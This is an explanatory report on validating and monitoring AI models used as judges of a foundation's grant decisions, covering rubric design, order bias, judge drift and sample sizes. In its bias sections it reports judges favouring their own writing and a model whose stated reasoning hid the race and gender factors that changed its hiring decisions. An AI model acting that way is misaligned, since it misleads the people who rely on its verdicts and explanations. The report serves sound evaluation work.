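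Twenty decisions is a small sample, so the 95% interval for the new figure is wide, from about 27% to 73%. But the judge scored the same decisions both times, so the foundation can look at the verdicts that changed. If six verdicts in office B got worse and none got better, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. At least 12 verdicts changed across the two offices, and the reviewer could reread those files in about a day.

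*When Rubrics Backfire* (ICLR 2026) reports that ordinary-looking edits to the rubrics used by judges of AI output passed validation but cut the judges' accuracy on other material by up to 27.9%.

Results for separate groups also need a human comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) studies judges of software work, such as code summaries, and groups items by how much people agreed on them. GPT-4-turbo seemed to have an advantage in judging the content of summaries that people disagreed about, but a control using only human ratings showed the same advantage. The foundation should therefore measure how often a second reviewer agrees with the first in each office.

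### A sign in place of the criterion

The foundation's edit replaced the criterion with a sign of it that was easier to check. In office A, written answers are a good sign that officers dealt with objections, but in office B they are a poor one. Purdue's revised rubric had a similar problem because it used looking beyond one's own institution as the mark of initiative.

A model can make this kind of substitution even when nobody edits the rubric. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the judges were given only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below. The researchers traced much of the difference to features of the writing,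 such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement. A letter that matches the advertisement may be a sign of a suitable candidate, but the score differences between models did not reflect suitability, because every model wrote for the same candidates.

The largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points when the judges were also given the candidate's CV. Judges seem to rely less on an indirect sign when they have direct evidence of what it indicates, so a foundation that wants to know whether a project fits its aims should include the full project plan, not just the applicant's summary. Even with CVs, in the worst pairing of writing models, about two in 25 well-matched candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter.

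### Weights that nobody stated

Suppose one application scores 9 for its team and 5 for its plan, and another scores 6 and 8. If the team counts for 60% of the total, the first wins by 7.4 to 6.8. If it counts for 40%, the second wins by 7.2 to 6.6. A rubric that lists both criteria without weights doesn't determine which application wins, so a judge that picks a winner has relied on something that isn't in the rubric.

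In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this "silent value completion". They gave six open-weight models the exact results of two computer-generated answers on five pass-or-fail criteria. The models were allowed to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They got every clear case right, but when each answer was better on something, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 pairs. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, it chose the one that won on more criteria, although the prompt banned deciding by majority.

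Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, but reasoning can't make up for a missing rule. The much stronger GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves, with no rule for trade-offs in the prompt. It named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. When the prompt included an explicit rule, it named no winners.

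The foundation can set a rule without agreeing on exact weights. If its board decides that the team should count for between 30% and 45%, the second application wins at every weight in that range. If the range is 40% to 60%, either application could win, and the case should go to a person. Having a program calculate the total from the criterion scores is also safer, because a judge's overall score may not follow from them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites tests in which the criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's overall scores, but only 10% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's.

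Even with an agreed rule, a judge can reach a different verdict from the reviewer if it scores the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues applied one fixed rule to people's ratings of AI answers. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of other people's criterion scores.

### Changing one attribute at a time

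An organisation can find out how much weight its judge actually gives an attribute by changing that attribute in a file and keeping the rest the same. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They invented 10,800 profiles of web developers and 16 project briefs, systematically combining attributes such as experience, skills, daily rate and name. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated each of the 172,800 pairs three times, from 0 to 10, on how likely the client was to hire the developer for the project.

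In real profiles, attributes tend to go together. Experienced developers charge more and have more reviews, for example, so it is hard to tell which of these a model rewards. In the invented set, cheap and expensive developers had the same mix of experience, reviews and names, so any difference between their average scores came from the rate. The prompt set no weights, so these are the model's own:

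| Difference from a well-matched profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| **Too little experience** | −2.25 |
| **No track record on the platform** | −1.2 |
| **Very different skills** | −0.7 |
| **Daily rate above or below the client's** | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| **Prefers remote work, but the project is on site** | −0.5 |
| **Bachelor's degree instead of a master's** | −0.06 |
| **Female or Arabic-sounding name** | About 0 |

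A simple weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in scores. Most of the weights seem sensible, but being new to the platform lowered a developer's score more than having the wrong skills, which many clients might not want. The model also gave lower scores to developers who charged less than the client offered. Its explanation was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although the profiles listed each developer's years of experience.

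Names had almost no effect on scores on average, but their effect varied with the rest of the profile. With an otherwise perfect profile, a man with an Arabic-sounding name scored 0.026 points lower than one with a European name, but lacking experience lowered his score by 0.071 points less. Gaps this small would rarely change a decision. However, names had a larger effect when the model ranked three developers side by side, and when Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the scoring test with writers of web content, female-sounding names lowered scores on average. A finding of little bias for one job and prompt may therefore not apply to another.

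The study tested only one model, which is now out of date, and did not include human recruiters. The researchers suggest having recruiters rate the same profiles, which would show whether they give each factor the same weight as the model does.

The foundation could do this on a small scale by taking an old file and varying five things: whether the officer answered the objection, the team's record, the cost, the length of the notes and the applicant's name. Two values for each gives 2⁵ = 32 versions. The weight of long notes is the average score of the 16 versions that have them minus the average of the 16 that don't. If an answered objection adds 1.2 points and long notes add 0.9, the judge gives three quarters as much credit for length as for the criterion. The reviewer can score a few versions of several files, and the foundation can then compare the reviewer's weights with the judge's.

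### The order of scores and criteria

The order in which a rubric lists its score levels can affect the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges on AI-written answers and summaries and on 96 human-written stories. They rotated the five score levels so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored the order would pick each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even.

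The bias was often worse with only two levels, such as "sound" and "unsound". With two levels, Gemma 3 27B chose one position about 59% of the time and the other about 41% on average, by the study's measure of bias.

The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests.

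These shifts can change which text scores highest. Averaging scores over ten orders of the score levels, instead of using only the standard order, changed the top-scoring text out of four in 15% to 41% of cases. Some of these changes probably only broke ties, which are common when scores are whole numbers from a single order.

Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect, and describing the levels in a paragraph instead of a list made the bias about a fifth worse. Adding worked examples for the top and bottom of the scale reduced it by a third. Averaging over different orders improved agreement with people the most. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, while running the same order ten times gave only 8%. Repeating one prompt, as in Rubin and Grissom's study, therefore leaves most of this problem unsolved. Averaging over orders mainly helped strongly biased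 judges, and it never raised the correlation with human scores by more than about 0.08.

Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt removes the effect of criterion order. Rao and Callison-Burch did this in their main tests to avoid halo effects, in which an impression from one criterion influences the scores on others. Separate prompts require more calls to the model, and the order of the score levels can still matter.

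### What the model adds where the rubric is silent

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with altered names and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, race and gender made almost no difference to whom the models would interview. When the researchers added details an employer might well include, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points.

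An employer would have had trouble finding the cause by reading the prompt. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture left the gaps about the same size. The models' explanations didn't help either. On 63 résumés, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

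Other prompts produce the opposite bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models on invented candidates who differed only in stated gender or race. Women got lower scores for jobs whose advertisements used words like "competitive" and "decisive", and non-White candidates got lower scores when the advertisement asked for qualities like "seamless cultural fit". The job titles also differed in the gender test, so the wording of the advertisements may not explain the whole effect.

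The direction of the bias can also change with the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 percentage points. An OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. An organisation has to test its own combination of model and prompt because it can't predict the result.

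The simplest remedy is to remove names. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés, removing names eliminated nearly all of the models' preference for women, while instructions to be fair were not enough. But other details in a file can reveal a candidate's race or gender. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, models also favoured candidates with ties to historically Black colleges. The researchers brought the gaps below 2.5 points by editing how the models represented race and gender internally, which requires access to the models' weights. All of these studies concern job applicants, and none had a model judge an employer's past decisions.

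### Judges that favour their own writing

A precise rubric might seem to leave no room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. Twelve models judged AI output, including their own. For each judge, the researchers calculated:

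self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, GPT-OSS-120B's was 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. Four of the 12 judges showed no clear self-preference. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and few were clearly above 1. High accuracy doesn't rule out self-preference, since GPT-5 got about 97% of the code checks right.

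Some of this apparent preference may come from repeated misreading, since a model that misreads a task when it writes the code may misread it the same way when it judges the code. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were similarly hard to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups. That makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out repeated misreading.

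On more subjective criteria for judging medical advice, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100. On the simple instructions, a majority vote of five models from different companies reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and more reasoning didn't help. Judging criteria one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all together, so using this method to avoid bias from the order of criteria may make self-preference a little worse.

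Models also favour their own writing when they judge documents about people. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés and then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. Telling the judge to ignore who wrote a résumé, or having it vote with smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. Pagan and colleagues compared AI-written letters only with each other and found a much smaller effect. When the judges could see the CV, none favoured its own letters by more than 0.22 points out of 10.

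The same thing could happen when people use AI to draft the justifications for their decisions, though none of these studies tested this. Suppose an officer asks a model to write up the reasons for a grant, and the model overlooks a referee's doubt. If the foundation uses the same model as its judge, the judge may also overlook the doubt and pass the decision. It might fail the same decision from a colleague who wrote "Strong team, worth the risk".

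The foundation could test for this by having several models rewrite the officers' reasons in 50 old files without adding any facts. The judge's verdicts should stay the same whichever model did the rewriting.

### Whether a written rubric is easier to check

Defenders of rubrics can reply that people can read and test a rubric, while a reviewer's habits may stay hidden. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, separate and open to independent checking. With such a rubric, an officer who disputes a verdict can point to the criterion and the passage in the file that meets it. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a rubric as the specification of a measurement. It audits the judge that the rubric produces, edits the rubric where the judge fails, and tests it again.

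The reply is more convincing about testing the judge than about reading its prompt. Researchers found the biases described above by changing one thing and running the judge again. Nobody could have found the effect of a culture description or a list's order just by reading the prompt. Publishing the rubric would show officers the criteria, but not how the judge applies them.

A basic test is whether the judge responds to the criteria at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, as a judge of AI-written medical answers. Another model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 17% to 32% of cases. Some of the pairs may have been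 faulty, and current models would probably do much better. The foundation could easily run the reversal test by asking whether the officer left a serious objection unanswered, instead of whether the officer dealt with every serious objection, and checking that the judge's answers reverse.

The organisation should also run the judge without the rubric, asking only whether each decision was sound. If the judge agrees with the reviewer on 80% of decisions with the rubric and 79% without it, the rubric probably conveys very little of the reviewer's standard. The model and the reviewer may already judge most grants alike. The organisation should therefore look at decisions where the reviewer's standard differs from the model's judgement without the rubric, such as risky projects that the reviewer would back. If the rubric works, adding it should raise agreement on those decisions in both offices.

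## How agreement changes after a judge is put to use

Judge drift is a change over time in a judge's agreement with the human standard it is meant to reproduce. Suppose the foundation's judge agreed with the reviewer on 80% of decisions in January, but on only 70% in a December retest. The provider may have replaced the model, or a staff member may have edited the prompt. Officers may be making different kinds of decision or writing them up differently. The reviewer may also have become stricter. Each of these changes can cause drift, and each needs a different remedy.

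People disagree about how long a test like the one in January remains valid. The best evidence concerns changes of model and comes from studies of student essays, research papers and AI output. None of the studies below followed a judge of human decisions over time.

### Twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores. The essays were all human work: 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English-language student essays. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba scored them, three times each. (One of the 12 has no English scores, because its provider withdrew it partway through the study.)

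The ENEM essays receive a total score from 0 to 1,000 across five criteria. The judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet their correlations with the human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, as correlation doesn't measure severity.

Two trained people scored each English essay, and their average scores differed by about 1% of the scale. The eleven model judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale. Eleven judges would be expected to span a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges.

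A judge's severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM essays, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting the model's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced that share to 10%, but the corrected judge also passed 16% that would have failed on their human scores, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

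Sunkavalli also tested for halo effects, in which a judgement on one criterion influences the scores on others. The judges showed less of this than trained people when both scored the same two sets of English essays on the same criteria. On one set, the typical judge had a halo measure of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. An earlier comparison had suggested the opposite, but it compared judges of the Portuguese essays with people who had scored the English ones. Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the first result and regards the question as open. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo effect.

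### Five new versions

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. All five changes shifted severity by more than chance would explain:

| ENEM essays | Average compared with human scores | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5** | −101 to −56 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6** | −56 to −189 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
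| **Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6** | −127 to −147 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| **Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite** | −148 to −23 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick** | +30 to −40 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

Weighted kappa, which measures agreement with people, rose in two cases and fell in two, and the Llama result was unclear. Kappa rose when the new version's average moved towards the human average and fell when it moved away. Llama's average went from slightly above the human average to about as far below it.

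The correlation with human scores hardly changed in any of the five cases. The new versions ranked the essays about as well as the old ones but used the scale differently. An organisation that tracked only correlation would have missed even the 133-point fall between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A school that scored last year's class with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with 4.6 would think its students' writing had become much worse.

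Sunkavalli used all the models through one hosting service, so changes in the service's software may have caused part of these shifts.

### Whether newer judges are stricter or better

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found an even larger shift when models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers a score on the "accept" side. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave such a score to only 10% of the same papers. Ninety-five papers went from accept to reject, and none went the other way. The conference's human reviewers give an accept-side score in about 24% of their reviews, so by their standard the older version was much too lenient and the newer one too strict.

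The newer version, Opus 5.5, also listed more faults, with a median of 27 per paper compared with 12 for the older version. Another model checked a sample of both versions' criticisms against the papers and found that the text supported 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's. Opus 5.5 may therefore have been harsher partly because it noticed more faults.

Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't help. In a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% after being told this and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Ignoring the ratings and taking the top 30% of each version's ranking worked better. The two versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings. But this didn't bring either version measurably closer to the human scores.

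A new version of a judge model can be more lenient than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open-weight models on research proposals based on conference submissions. They kept fixed copies of the models, so no hosting service could have altered them. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average score hardly changed. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments about each one, so the comments alone would not have revealed the problem.

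An organisation can correct a judge that scores everything too high or too low, but it can't use one that gives nearly everything the same score. If a new version ranks items differently, as Gemma 4 did, converting the old scores can't reproduce the new ranking, so the organisation must rescore everything or keep the old version.

If a funder had used these judges to choose the best 30% of proposals, changing versions would have replaced 37% to 59% of its choices. Part of that is noise, because running the same version twice also changes the selection. The version change itself added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

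Upgrading a judge may not improve it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four datasets, mostly of AI output. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size brought a clear gain, and only on two datasets. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it.

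Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If each is right on 85% of decisions but they make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 30%. Also, in most of the tests by Yang and colleagues, the judge chose the better of two answers, which can't show whether it has become harsher or more lenient.

Refusing every upgrade would also have a drawback, since newer models can be better judges. Zhang and Yang chose test proposals for being clearly flawed or clearly sound, and Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 separated the two groups much better than their predecessors did.

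### An edited prompt

A small change in a judging prompt's wording can shift scores as much as a new model does. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT scored the same eight AI-written outputs with three versions of a judging prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. ChatGPT marked all eight outputs as breaking the required format with the first version, and none with the other two. The sample is very small, but it shows how one criterion can control the whole score.

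People may make such edits without expecting them to affect the scores. In Guo's study, removing one sentence that told the model not to inflate or deflate its scores raised the share of accepted papers by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. An organisation also may not have written all of its judge's prompt. Guo ran the Claude models through Anthropic's coding tool, which adds its own instructions. Replacing those instructions with one line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82% to 57% but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings.

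An organisation can prevent some of this by keeping every version of the prompt, recording which one produced each verdict, and never averaging scores from different versions. Before adopting an edit, it can also rescore old files with the edited prompt and check which verdicts change.

### Different decisions

The judge's overall agreement with people can fall when the mix of decisions changes, even if the model, the prompt and the reviewer stay the same. After the foundation edited its rule about objections, the judge agreed with the reviewer on 83% of decisions in office A but only 50% in office B. Overall agreement was still 80%, because office B made only a tenth of the decisions. If office B made half of them, overall agreement would fall to 67%.

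Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested whether a judge can adapt when the mix of high and low scores changes. Two models judged AI output rather than human decisions, scoring a stream of 500 shopping chatbot replies from 1 to 5. From time to time, a program rewrote the judge's prompt using the human scores for earlier replies. After reply 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of scores in the stream.

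With one rewriting method, GPT-5.4 nano's typical error just before the change was 0.37 points, 58% lower than with the original prompt. Just after the change, it rose to 0.66 points, 12% higher than with the original, probably because the rewritten prompt had become too closely fitted to the earlier replies. After more rewriting, the error fell to 0.52 points by the end, 25% lower than with the original. Most of the methods likewise regained only part of their earlier advantage.

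The method's error over the whole stream fell from 0.53 to 0.47 when the program rewrote the prompt as soon as recent errors became too large, instead of on a schedule. But Kleinkop and colleagues gave the program a human score for every reply immediately, and an organisation that had such scores for its own decisions wouldn't need a judge. With only a few labels a month, the foundation would notice a change much later and have less material for a new prompt.

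### A reviewer who becomes stricter

A reviewer's standard can change within a single round of labelling, through criteria drift, or slowly over many months. The best evidence of slow change concerns people judging AI answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. It analysed 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that didn't change during that time.

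For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, which usually means the same person or household, so the trend didn't come only from stricter newcomers. People who arrived later were also stricter from their first vote.

Visitors may also have asked harder questions over time. The researchers can't rule this out completely because the data don't include the questions themselves. But the rise was nearly as large after they adjusted for language, subject and several signs of difficulty, and it was still 1.3 points a month for easy questions in English.

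When people picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Their standard for a good enough answer had changed without affecting which answer they thought was better. Chatbots improved very quickly in those years, which gave people a reason to expect more. Grant decisions may not improve nearly as fast, so a grant reviewer's standard may be steadier.

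If the foundation's reviewer becomes stricter, a judge that hasn't changed will seem increasingly lenient. The foundation could measure the change by mixing old files into the reviewer's pile, as it could for criteria drift. Chen and colleagues similarly used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average model's upward trend from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

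### How anchors reveal a changed judge

An anchor set is a fixed group of items with human labels that never change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses one to find out whether a judge has changed:

1. People label the anchors before the judge goes into use.
2. The original judge scores all of them. The average difference between its scores and the human labels is the baseline gap.
3. Once the judge is in use, a program regularly slips it a randomly chosen anchor and records the new gap.
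4. The program keeps a running bet against the claim that the average gap is still the same. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each anchor:

new stake = old stake × [1 + bet size × (observed gap − baseline gap)]

5. When the stake has multiplied twentyfold, the program raises an alarm.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the foundation's judge was 0.10 more generous than the reviewer at first. The provider then changes the model, and the gap grows to 0.25. With a bet size of 2, each anchor multiplies the stake by:

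1 + 2 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 1.3

The stake is 17.9 after 11 anchors and 23.3 after 12, so the alarm sounds at the twelfth. In practice the gap varies from anchor to anchor, and the stake falls as well as rises. Li's version rescales the gaps, which halves the difference and limits the bet, so it would need at least 24 anchors in this example.

If the judge hasn't changed, gaps above and below the baseline balance out on average and the bet is fair. A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The program runs a second bet on the judge becoming harsher, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%. A judge with five criteria needs ten bets, and the alarm then sounds at 100 instead of 20.

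This guarantee matters because people tend to check a monitor repeatedly. Li also reran an ordinary significance test after every new anchor. On AI-written chatbot answers, it raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

The method still needs many anchors to detect a small change. Li tested it on chatbot answers by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which graded slightly more leniently. The program detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one anchor after every five new items, but in only four runs with 50 anchors and one after every 20 items.

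When the foundation knows the model has changed, it can compare the two versions' scores for the same anchors. In Sunkavalli's audit, 20 essays would have been enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, about 20 points out of 1,000, would have needed around 100 essays.

The anchors should resemble the decisions being judged. Zhang and Yang used an anchor set with extra clear-cut cases, which made Gemma 4 look 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3. On a broader set of proposals, the difference was 0.11 and might have been zero.

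### What anchors can't reveal

The text and human label of each anchor stay the same, so only a change in the model or its prompt can move the gap. If the reviewer has become stricter since labelling the anchors, the judge will still match the old labels as well as it did in January, and no alarm will go off. The foundation can detect the change only by getting fresh labels. It also needs them to find out if the judge does badly on a new kind of decision, which the anchors don't include.

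| What changed | Judge rescores the anchors | Reviewer relabels the anchors | Both assess recent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model or prompt** | Scores change | Labels stay the same | Agreement may change |
| **Kinds of decision** | Scores stay the same | Labels stay the same | Agreement may change |
| **Reviewer's standard** | Scores stay the same | Labels change | Agreement may change |

The last column shows that testing the judge only on recent decisions can reveal that something is wrong but not what, so the foundation needs all three checks. Rescoring the anchors costs very little, so the foundation can do it every week and ask for the reviewer's time less often.

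### Human panels drift too

Human judges drift too, so it would be unfair to count drift only against the model. The Arena voters changed their standard a great deal in 15 months, and a foundation that kept its human panel would have to deal with members who leave, get tired or change their minds.

The model is easier to keep constant than the human reviewers. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the model, prompt and settings the same for years, and can show that they still give the same scores. With a hosted model, it can keep its own prompt and ask for a dated version, but only for as long as the provider offers that version. With human reviewers, it can keep the rubric, training examples and files the same, but it can't restore the way a reviewer judged files months earlier. Reviewers will also remember some of the old files, so having them relabel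 those files is only an approximate test of whether their judgement has changed.

But when a model does change, it can change a lot at once. Between two versions of Claude Opus released seven months apart, the share of accepted papers fell by 52 percentage points. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured, "both are bad" votes would rise by about 12 points in seven months, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. A new version also affects every verdict as soon as it replaces the old one, whereas a panel of three that loses one member still has two people who know the old standard.

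Keeping a judge unchanged also ties it to the standard of the people who labelled the first validation sample. This is a drawback if the reviewer's judgment has since improved, but an advantage if the reviewer has merely grown used to poor files. The foundation's board must decide whether to judge December's decisions by January's standard or the current one. It can also ask for figures for both standards, as Chen and colleagues recommend for ratings of AI.

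## How many human labels a validation needs, and which ones

The foundation could tell in December that its judge had got worse only because somebody had tested it in January. The right size for that first test depends on what the foundation wants the judge for, since a mistake could damage somebody's career in one use while wasting only ten minutes in another.

### What each use requires

Suppose the reviewer has time to read 200 of 5,000 decisions, and the foundation uses the judge to rank the most doubtful ones first. If a tenth of all decisions are unsound, a random 200 would contain about 20 unsound ones. If the judge's top 200 contain 60, the reviewer finds three times as many in the same time. The reviewer's ordinary work already provides labels for the top 200, and labelling another 100 random decisions would show how much better the judge's ranking is than random selection.

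The main risk in a human review queue is too many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that check AI output at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. At first only 0.6% of their flags were right, so analysts had to read about 167 flags to find one real failure. The company softened the rubrics, chose the model separately for each judge, and flagged an output only when it failed every one of several repeated runs. After that, 49% of flags were right.

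Requiring unanimous runs can also miss real failures. If each of three independent runs detects a fault 80% of the time, all three will detect it only 51% of the time. Russell's team guarded against this by testing the judges on an artificial set of egregious failures, and all 21 judges caught every one. That is reassuring about the worst cases, but an unanswered objection in a grant file is much less obvious.

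To estimate what share of its decisions were unsound, the foundation needs human labels for a random sample of them. It can also use those labels to correct the judge's total. The judge doesn't have to reach a minimum level of agreement with the human labels, because the corrected estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor.

Ruling on one officer's decision needs much stronger evidence. For the board to be 95% confident that at least 95% of the judge's flags are right, the reviewer has to check 59 random flags and find no mistakes, or 93 and find no more than one. If only 95% of flags were right, the chance of finding no mistakes in 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Even a judge that passes could be wrong about one flagged officer in 20, so a person should still read the file before the foundation acts on a flag.

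### Labels that can count against the judge

The reviewer should label the files without seeing the judge's verdicts. Zheng and colleagues found that people shown a GPT-4 judgement that contradicted their own were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. If the reviewer changed their labels that often, a judge that really disagrees with them on 20% of decisions would seem to disagree on only 13%.

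At least two people should label part of the sample, because reviewers' accidental errors can make an accurate judge look inaccurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are unsound, and the reviewer mislabels 5% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. The reviewer then labels 45 + 95 = 140 decisions unsound. A judge that makes no mistakes flags the 100 unsound decisions, but only 95 of them are among the 140, so it appears to detect only 68% of unsound decisions.

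A second reviewer who made mistakes equally often would disagree with the first on about 10% of files, and the foundation would notice the problem. Researchers often have no such warning. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks for AI-written text contain no data on whether human raters give the same text the same rating twice, and that agreement between raters is often below the accepted thresholds.

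The second reviewer's files must include some on which the judge and the first reviewer agree. If the foundation rechecks only the labels that the judge contradicts, it will correct the first reviewer's mistakes that lower the judge's score but leave those that raise it.

The test also needs files that nobody used to write the prompt. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, recommends revising the prompt until the judge consistently matches the human labels, and then testing it on new inputs. Suppose the foundation skips the second step and picks the best of ten prompts using the same 50 decisions, and each prompt's true agreement with the reviewer is 80%. If the prompts make independent mistakes, the best one will score about 89% on average by luck. Prompts for the same model share many mistakes, so luck would raise the score by less than this, but the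 foundation can only find out how much less by testing the prompt on new files.

### Finding enough unsound decisions

The foundation's first test had 100 decisions, but only ten were unsound, and the judge caught two of them. The 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 6% to 51%, which is too wide to be much use.

Suppose the foundation now expects a detection rate near 80% and wants to know it to within 10 percentage points. The usual formula gives:

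unsound decisions needed = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 61.5, or 62

If a tenth of decisions are unsound, people must label about 620 random files to find 62 unsound ones. At half an hour per file, that takes 310 hours. If 26% are unsound, as in the board's sample, about 240 files are enough.

The foundation can reduce the work by looking harder where unsound decisions are likely. Suppose referees raised a serious objection in 1,000 of the 5,000 files, and those files contain 400 of the 500 unsound decisions. People label 200 random files from each group:

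| | All decisions | Files labelled | Unsound decisions found | Weight of each file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious objection** | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 5 |
| **No serious objection** | 4,000 | 200 | 5 | 20 |

If the judge is equally good in both groups, these 400 files give the same 10-point margin as 620 random ones and save 110 hours.

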